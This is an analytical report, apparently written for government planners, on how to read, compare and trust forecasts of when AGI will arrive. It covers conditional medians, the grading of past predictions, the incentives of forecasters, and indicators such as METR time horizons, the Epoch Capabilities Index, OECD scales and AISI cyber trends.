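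Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. The answers are easy to misread because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a conditional forecast describes what tends to happen alongside a policy, whereas policymakers want to know what the policy would cause. If Congress would restrict AI only after a frightening leap in capability, forecasters asked about a future with restrictions would rightly predict early AGI, even if the restrictions would delay it.

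### The spread, and the age of the forecast

A forecast given as a single year may be the median, with half the probability on either side, or the mode, the most likely individual year. *AI 2027* used the mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, while 2027 was still his most likely year. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes before the median, and a reader who mistakes the mode for the median will think the forecaster expects AGI sooner than they do.

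Expert forecasts vary because each forecaster is unsure and because forecasters disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounts for roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts across all questions. The median expert's range therefore understates how far apart the experts are. A model's forecasts can also be overconfident. The forecaster Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of the automated coder arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for problems he had not thought of.

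Forecasts can go out of date quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his own median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, all of the group's forecasters expected a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", to arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median for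 this milestone had been about 2030.

The main reason for the November change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The same reasoning gives a factor of only about 1.24 at the low end of METR's range. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot examine all of the evidence. He has read the same report and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

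AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. The publication is new, but the answers predate everything that AI Futures Project reacted to in 2026.

### The latest values

The heads of AI companies have mostly given dates without a method or a probability. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027, which is close to the one Anthropic gave the White House. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the company heads only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, a better record than their critics suggest.

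| Forecaster and source | When made | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100. If so: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100. If so: 50% by 2047 |
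| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | By early 2026 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI, some versions including robotics | About five years from 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
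| AI Futures Project, same update | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, in Gizmodo | Early 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, in RAND Forecasting Initiative | By late 2025 | AGI, with no definition | 2030–2035 |

Definitions do not explain all of these differences. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than human labour, so it should come later than the institute's AGI, yet its median is eight years earlier. The two groups must either expect different rates of progress or have reacted differently to the questions. The institute's panel and AI Futures Project also disagree on substance, although the panel answered six months before the METR report.

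### From a median to the probability that matters

The institute's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Without that condition, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Interpolating between these puts the unconditional median at about 2058, so quoting the conditional median without its condition makes AGI look about eight years closer.

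The multiplication is only approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different experts. For example, three experts might give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 30% and 70% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own probabilities for 2050 are 30%, 24% and 66.5%, with a median of 30%. If the same conditional chances belonged to different experts, the median could be above 40% instead, so calculating it requires each expert's answers to both questions.

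A government planning a programme with a six-year lead time needs to know the probability that AGI arrives before the programme is finished. If work starts at the end of 2026, that is the probability of AGI before the end of 2032. A planner who looked only at the median of 2050 might start in 2044 to finish just in time, and would have about a 40% chance of being too late.

The institute's figures give about a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2032 is roughly 20% at most. Spreading that 20% evenly over the 13 years from 2026 puts about 9% in the first six. A more realistic curve would start low and rise. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, gives about 4% by 2032 when fitted to the three published dates. The panel's answers therefore imply a probability of roughly 4% to 9% by 2032, depending entirely on the choice of curve.

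The 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey is the better one to use because it has a published early quantile as well as a median. Its forecast for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between them gives 20% by 2032, but the first 10% covers years that have almost all passed without HLMI, so it must be excluded. That leaves 10 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or about an 11% chance of HLMI by 2032. The same calculation for full automation, again with straight lines, gives about 4%. The medians for the two wordings are 69 years apart, but the probabilities for a six-year programme differ by only about seven percentage points.

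The AI Futures Project's forecast leads to a very different plan. If AI that can automate all white-collar work has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, its chance by the end of 2032 must be at least that high, provided nobody slows development. The six-year probability therefore depends far more on whose forecast a government trusts than on the choice of curve or the wording of the survey. Whether even a 4% chance justifies starting now depends on what the programme costs and how much harm it would prevent.

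## Judging how far a forecast can be trusted

No forecast of AGI has resolved yet, so a government choosing between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project has to judge them on indirect evidence. It can look at how older predictions of human-level AI turned out and how accurate today's forecasters have been on shorter-term questions that have already resolved.

### The record of past predictions

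In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, but 34 of the 95 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

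The most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the dataset has no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column recording whether the prediction relied on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. The samples are tiny, and the differences don't show who was more accurate. Sarma and colleagues still cite the original finding in their 2026 review.

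The cluster around twenty years does not depend on that column. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 show the same cluster, which suggests that people say "twenty years away" when they don't know. The answer could also reflect a consistent belief, since someone who gives AGI the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year will always put the median twenty years ahead. The record is still evidence against that belief, because it implies only a one in eight chance of getting from 1952 to 2012 without AGI. The record is much weaker evidence against long forecasts, since a prediction made in 1970 for 2070 could not have failed by 2012.

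Armstrong and Sotala also explain why predictions of AGI timelines are likely to be poor. Experts do well at repetitive tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right. AGI would happen once, and most people who predict it get no feedback. They suggest breaking the problem into parts and practising on related questions that do give feedback.

### Questions that have already resolved

A common way to grade forecasts on such questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Anthropic, for example, has forecast "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%, using a more precise definition. If the period ends without powerful AI, a 6% forecast would score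 0.0036 and a 70% forecast would score 0.49. Anthropic's statement to the White House can't be scored this way because it gave no probability. Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had also predicted intermediate steps, which outsiders could have checked sooner.

A single question says little about a forecaster, so it is better to look at groups of them. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared its experts' forecasts on AI benchmarks with what happened, and the experts underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project found the opposite for its own, much faster scenario. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The individual measures varied a lot:

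- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, because the published graph contained an error.

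Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% by averaging these measures across categories. The median pace across the 15 individual predictions was 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, and they did not want those seven to dominate. Their choice is reasonable, since they are mostly unsure about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. A grader who used the median of the individual predictions would have reported that the scenario was not far behind schedule.

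The AI Futures Project's grade for uplift was low for a different reason. The project had set the scenario's starting value for uplift before METR published a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools. It then lowered its estimate for early 2025, which left its estimate for the end of the year about where the scenario had started. In a reply to a reader, the project concedes that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

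A scenario also cannot show whether its writers are well calibrated, because it describes one path and gives no probabilities. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that a specific hypothesis can be useful even when it is unlikely. The grade of 65% therefore measures how fast the world moved compared with *AI 2027*, but not how far a planner can trust the probabilities that Kokotajlo gives elsewhere.

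Other graders have reached different verdicts. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review that uses a benchmark of how well AI operates a computer, finds that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. Astral Codex Ten gives Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* high marks overall, but notes that American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI victories over humans at the game Diplomacy both came in 2022, well before he expected them. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, is a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

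The choice of grader matters most when a prediction is vague. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that large technology companies would earn over $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an AI-assisted website that scores forecasts, marks this as confirmed based on the companies' combined cloud revenue, much of which is unrelated to AI. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is more cautious about the essay as a whole. It counts three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four still open or too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Officials who are told that a forecast was right should ask who graded it and whether the forecaster had defined its terms beforehand.

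Checking a model's inputs can be more informative than checking its final date. According to a retrospective by Alexander, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model predicted spending on computing and the price of computing quite well but underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a 3.7-fold one. Her estimate came mainly from a paper on an image-recognition task that was already easy, so little room for improvement remained. The final date was badly off as a result, but someone who checked only whether AGI had arrived would not yet have noticed.

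Forecasters' results on resolved questions don't automatically carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be well calibrated on next year's test scores but poorly calibrated on a vague event decades away. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. The resolved questions do justify a modest adjustment. If a group has underestimated progress on benchmarks, its dates are probably somewhat too late, at least for milestones that resemble benchmarks. These results don't reduce the separate uncertainty about how benchmark performance translates to the wider economy.

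### Dates that move in both directions

Over the long run, most AGI forecasts have moved earlier. Forecasts on Metaculus's AGI questions went from about fifty years away to about five years away as of 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. In late 2025, some prominent forecasters moved to later dates, including Kokotajlo, who went from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, he moved his median for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

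Their reasons for the April change show how much judgement goes into such a date. Kokotajlo cites newer METR measurements and cuts his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple trend with a four-month doubling time, that lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. That is more than a third of the total shift, and it came from a revised opinion about what the measurements mean.

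The update also cites the February grading as a reason for earlier dates, although the grading had found progress slower than in *AI 2027*. These are compatible because, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in 2028, which was still earlier than Kokotajlo's median of late 2029 at the time of the grading. A headline reading "AI progress slower than forecast" would have led a minister to expect later dates when the forecasters were about to move theirs earlier.

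Revisions in both directions are a good sign. A forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now, so an outsider shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next change. By this standard, the decades of movement towards earlier dates suggest that the older forecasts were too late, although part of the movement could come from different people answering the questions. The size of the revisions matters too. A median that moves by a year and a half in one quarter is a poor basis for a schedule, and a planner should be suspicious of a stated range too narrow to allow for such moves.

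### Signals that are firmer than dates

Sarma and colleagues rank the signals that people use to judge how close AGI is:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AGI needs more than computing power |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions and participants vary |
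| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | New methods or tests could break the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree about how AI spreads |

According to the note under the ranking, the ratings measure each signal's consistency and independence, not its accuracy for specific timelines. Computing power, for example, rates high because it is measurable and has grown steadily, but using that growth to forecast a year for AGI still requires the kind of assumption that went wrong in Cotra's model.

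The high rating for movement towards earlier dates is harder to defend, since the movement is calculated from the same dates that rate low. The change can still be sound when neither date is. If a survey's respondents are always ten years too pessimistic, comparing two rounds cancels out the error. But the rating also depends on the forecasts being independent, and they often aren't. Kokotajlo's April update, for example, gives some weight to respected AI company researchers who keep saying that automated research is coming soon. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

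The ranking is a judgement. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting of the RAND review that contains it, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The makers of those models are among the companies whose progress the review assesses, and the review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they forecast. The ranking is sensible on its merits, but the way the review was produced is a reason to check its claims against their sources. Its use of Armstrong and Sotala's retracted comparison is another reason, although human authors have repeated that comparison too, so the drafting method may have had nothing to do with it.

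### Reflexivity and incentives

Unlike a weather forecast, a technology forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Moore's law began in 1965 as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry then based its planning on it, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same. This helped keep the forecast accurate for decades, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

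AGI forecasts could work in the same way by attracting money and talent. They could also defeat themselves if an alarming date leads governments to restrict development. Moore's law is an imperfect guide to either case. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", where enough work and money reliably produce results, from progress that needs a new insight, whose timing nobody can plan. Chip-making advanced mostly by grind. If AGI does too, a widely believed forecast may help make itself true, but if AGI needs a new insight, investment will speed up related work without guaranteeing when the insight comes.

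Because forecasts can influence the events they predict, it is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a company's forecast persuades investors to fund data centres, and forecasters then cite those data centres as a sign that AGI is near. The data centres provide real computing power, but the investors' confidence adds little evidence to the original forecast. When officials see high investment alongside early forecast dates, they should ask how much the investors knew beyond what forecasters had told them.

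People who publish AGI dates usually gain something from being believed. AI companies use early dates to raise money and recruit, and Anthropic used its date to ask for more electricity. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on near-term AGI. People who want a slowdown, including the AI Futures Project, benefit from urgency. Critics who have built a reputation on calling AI overhyped benefit from later dates. Even a cautious academic may find a forecast of twenty years convenient, because it makes their work sound relevant and a missed date would not embarrass them until after they retire.

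A forecaster's incentives should affect how much weight a forecast gets, but they don't show that it is wrong, and company staff know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't. The later dates that the AI Futures Project gave in 2025 weakened its own case for urgency, so they are better evidence of its good faith than the earlier dates it gave in 2026.

### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

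The best-known case against using such forecasts in government is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024). They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but no earlier event resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate it from theory, as an astronomer calculates the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is the forecaster's personal judgement, and judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the upper quartile of AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

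A good track record would not be enough to show that a forecast can be trusted, because errors about rare events barely affect ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts from each before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. That figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 would be enough. Nobody has a record that long either, so scores still could not reliably show which forecaster was better.

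They also argue that, to act legitimately, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that "a group of experts feels that the risk is 10%" is not one. This matters most for burdensome restrictions that would fall much harder on some people than on others, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of the probability of extinction, and much of their argument is weaker against forecasts of when AGI will arrive. An event with a 40% chance of happening by 2050 is not rare, so ordinary scoring can expose large errors. Within about a dozen questions, someone who gives 50% to events that really have a 10% chance will usually score worse than a forecaster who gives 10%. The difficulty is finding questions similar enough to AGI that the scores also indicate skill at forecasting it. Narayanan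 and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and think that skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others, but they object to how the milestones are defined. In 2024, over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but thought the forecast was of very little use to policymakers because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

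Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a government cannot avoid having a probability estimate. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asks how they can reject restrictions so confidently if the forecasts are that unreliable, since uncertainty "cuts both ways". In a discussion on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher argues that such a probability matters only in relation to a particular decision, and that the first step is to work out at what probability the decision would change.

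Suppose that a programme costs €1 billion and would prevent €20 billion of harm if AGI arrived within six years, but would have no benefit otherwise. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of AGI in that period is above 1/20, or 5%. A ministry that declines to fund it because "nobody can put a number on AGI" has acted as if the chance were below 5%. It would do better to write that estimate down so that others can challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to the essay, similarly argues that stated probabilities let others keep track of who turns out to be right. That conclusion is correct, although Metaculus has an obvious interest in it.

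Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when a government wants to restrict people's freedom and its main evidence is an estimate with no method behind it. The government should then have to justify the estimate, even though inaction also implies one. Their critics are most convincing about a government's own preparations, when these have to start years ahead and waiting is itself a choice. A rough probability is often enough for such decisions. If the break-even point were 1%, starting would be worthwhile under both the survey-based estimates of 4% to 11% within six years and the AI Futures Project's much higher figure.

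If the break-even point is 5%, some survey-based estimates fall above it and others below, so the decision depends on which forecaster the ministry believes. Track records provide too little evidence to settle which one it should believe. More precise arithmetic won't help, and the ministry would do better to look for a cheaper version of the programme or one that is useful even if AGI comes late.

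## Choosing indicators to watch

A ministry that cannot tell which forecaster to believe can watch the quantities they disagree about. These follow a rough causal order. Companies buy computing power, use it to build more capable systems, and may use those systems to speed up their own research. Other businesses then adopt the systems, and productivity and employment change last. Earlier indicators give more warning but show less about jobs or growth.

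Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring five domains, each of which bears on an open question:

- **Fluid intelligence:** scores on reasoning tests designed to resist memorisation. Can current methods produce genuine reasoning?
- **R&D automation:** the share of AI research and engineering that AI largely automates, and its contribution to new lines of research. Will AI speed up its own development?
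- **Economic utility:** productivity gains among workers of different skill levels, adoption beyond pilot projects, and national productivity statistics. How far will economic change lag behind capability?
- **Compute investment:** the cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with it. Does extra computing power bring diminishing returns?
- **Sensitive capabilities:** results on cyber, biological and other security tests. Is theoretical knowledge turning into practical ability?

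The domains will stay useful longer than the review's account of how well AI performs in each. The review places models well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but this is hard to reconcile with the score of roughly 85% it reports for one model in February 2026.

The table below lists the main indicators in causal order. It refers to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release.

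| Indicator | What it counts | Who publishes it, and how often | How early it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity and capital spending | Chips, data centre power, training costs, company investment | Epoch AI, as it gathers data; listed companies, quarterly | Often a year or more before the resulting models |
| Benchmarks and capability indexes | Scores on fixed sets of tasks | Epoch AI and AI companies, mostly when a model comes out | Months or years before wide use |
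| Time horizons | Length of task that AI completes at 50% or 80% success | METR, irregularly | Months or years before wide use |
| Cyber and biological evaluations | Success at hacking tasks, or at laboratory problems | AISI and AI companies, irregularly | Before release, if the tester has early access |
| AI's share of AI research | Research tasks that AI completes, and the speed of progress | OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, irregularly | Before public models show any acceleration |
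| Adoption and revenue | Firms that use AI, and what customers pay for it | Statistical offices, from every two weeks in the US to yearly in the EU; listed companies, quarterly | Before most effects on productivity and jobs |
| Productivity and employment | Output per hour; jobs and wages by occupation | Statistical offices, monthly or quarterly | Little or no warning |

### Inputs

Computing capacity is an early indicator because data centres take years to plan, build and connect to the grid. It is also relevant to the disagreement about scaling, but only when planners compare it with capability. If training costs kept rising while capability stalled, that would support the view that current methods will stop producing improvements.

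Officials who watched only computing capacity would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR concluded that it did not come from faster growth in training compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Better algorithms can raise capability without new data centers.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies share their models' perplexity, a measure that reflects improvements in algorithms. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower values. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but sees two problems. Models cut text into pieces of different sizes, which makes their scores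 hard to compare. Perplexity also misses everything developers do after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Perplexity can seriously understate AI progress. OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so an official who relied on them would have concluded that almost nothing was happening. Yet METR's time horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to more than three hours for GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2.

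### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the measure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
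4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve amounts to a simple rule:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

Here t is how long a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. A four-hour task then has even odds of success, a two-hour task has odds of 2 to 1, and a one-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

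The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

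The horizon's growth rate gets more attention than its level, and several different rates have been published. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and published new doubling times (METR, 2026).

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
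|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of row can change a forecast by more than a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in the January figures. A task that takes a person a working month, about 167 hours, is five doublings longer. AI would reach it in February 2027 on the trend since 2024, in September 2027 on the trend since 2023, and in July 2028 on the trend since 2019. The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's confidence interval for that model runs from under 3 hours to over 12, a difference of about two doublings.

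Part of the difference between the two suites comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some models from 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes, so a trend that begins there may be faster partly because it includes this easier range.

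Press reports lose these distinctions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but the original paper reported seven months. An official who quotes a doubling time should also give the year the trend starts.

For a given starting year, the doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would not change the doubling time because it would shift all the models by the same factor. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.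 METR (2026) examined a different source of error, noise in the task lengths, and thought that correcting it might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

The measure has also had too few long tasks. In January METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and, according to Newsroom America, adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

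### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and few tests suit both a model from 2023 and one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Its method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

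expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose every ten additional points of capability triple the odds of a correct answer. A model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 75%, one twenty points above 90%, and one thirty points above 96%. The last ten points of capability add only six percentage points to the score, so someone watching that benchmark alone would think progress had slowed. The index avoids this by relying more on harder tests, which it can place on the same scale because some models have taken both the easy and the hard ones.

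The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from those two. A score of 150 therefore does not correspond to any particular level of human ability. Test scores reliably show which of two models is better, but the claim that progress has doubled in speed also depends on a ten-point gain representing as much progress at the low end of the scale as at the high end.

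### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The OECD intends its nine scales to let policymakers check claims about AGI for themselves, without having to interpret test results. About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

Level 1 of each scale covers problems that AI has already solved. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably, so an impressive demonstration isn't enough. Ratings describe the state of the art across the field, and no single system needs to have all the abilities. Formal tests support some ratings, but many areas, including social interaction and creativity, have no adequate test, so experts use their own judgement.

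To test a company's claim that it has built AGI, an official would check each scale for evidence that the system performs at level 5. A clear failure on any one scale would be enough to reject the claim, though the company could reply that its definition of AGI excludes robotics. The scales are poor at detecting recent change because they have only five levels and the published ratings are two years old. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, a monthly expert survey starting the same year, and work on new tests in 2027.

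### Cyber capability as an early sign

AISI publishes trends in what models can do in sensitive fields. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around 10% in early 2024. The length of cyber task they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported results ahead of AISI's earlier trend.

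The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence argues in a July 2026 briefing paper that advances in AI may show up in cybersecurity before they show up in benchmarks. This is plausible because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and developers have made the fastest progress where they can train models on checkable results. Attackers and defenders can also use a new ability immediately. But most work is harder to check, so a jump in hacking ability is better evidence of progress in software and security than of progress toward AGI.

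The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, denies that there has been a jump. It points to a forecast from early 2025 that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Claude Mythos. The forum makes a similar case for finding security flaws. Even if it is right, cyber results are still worth watching, because predicting a dangerous ability does not make it less dangerous, though the ministry would have less reason to treat each new result as a surprise.

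Biological evaluations are harder to use in this way. Testing a model with questions about laboratory work is quick, but finding out whether it helps a novice do that work requires a trial with people, which can take longer than the time between model releases.

### AI's share of AI research

The biggest disagreement between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project is about how soon AI will speed up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains the most detailed published data series on this. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

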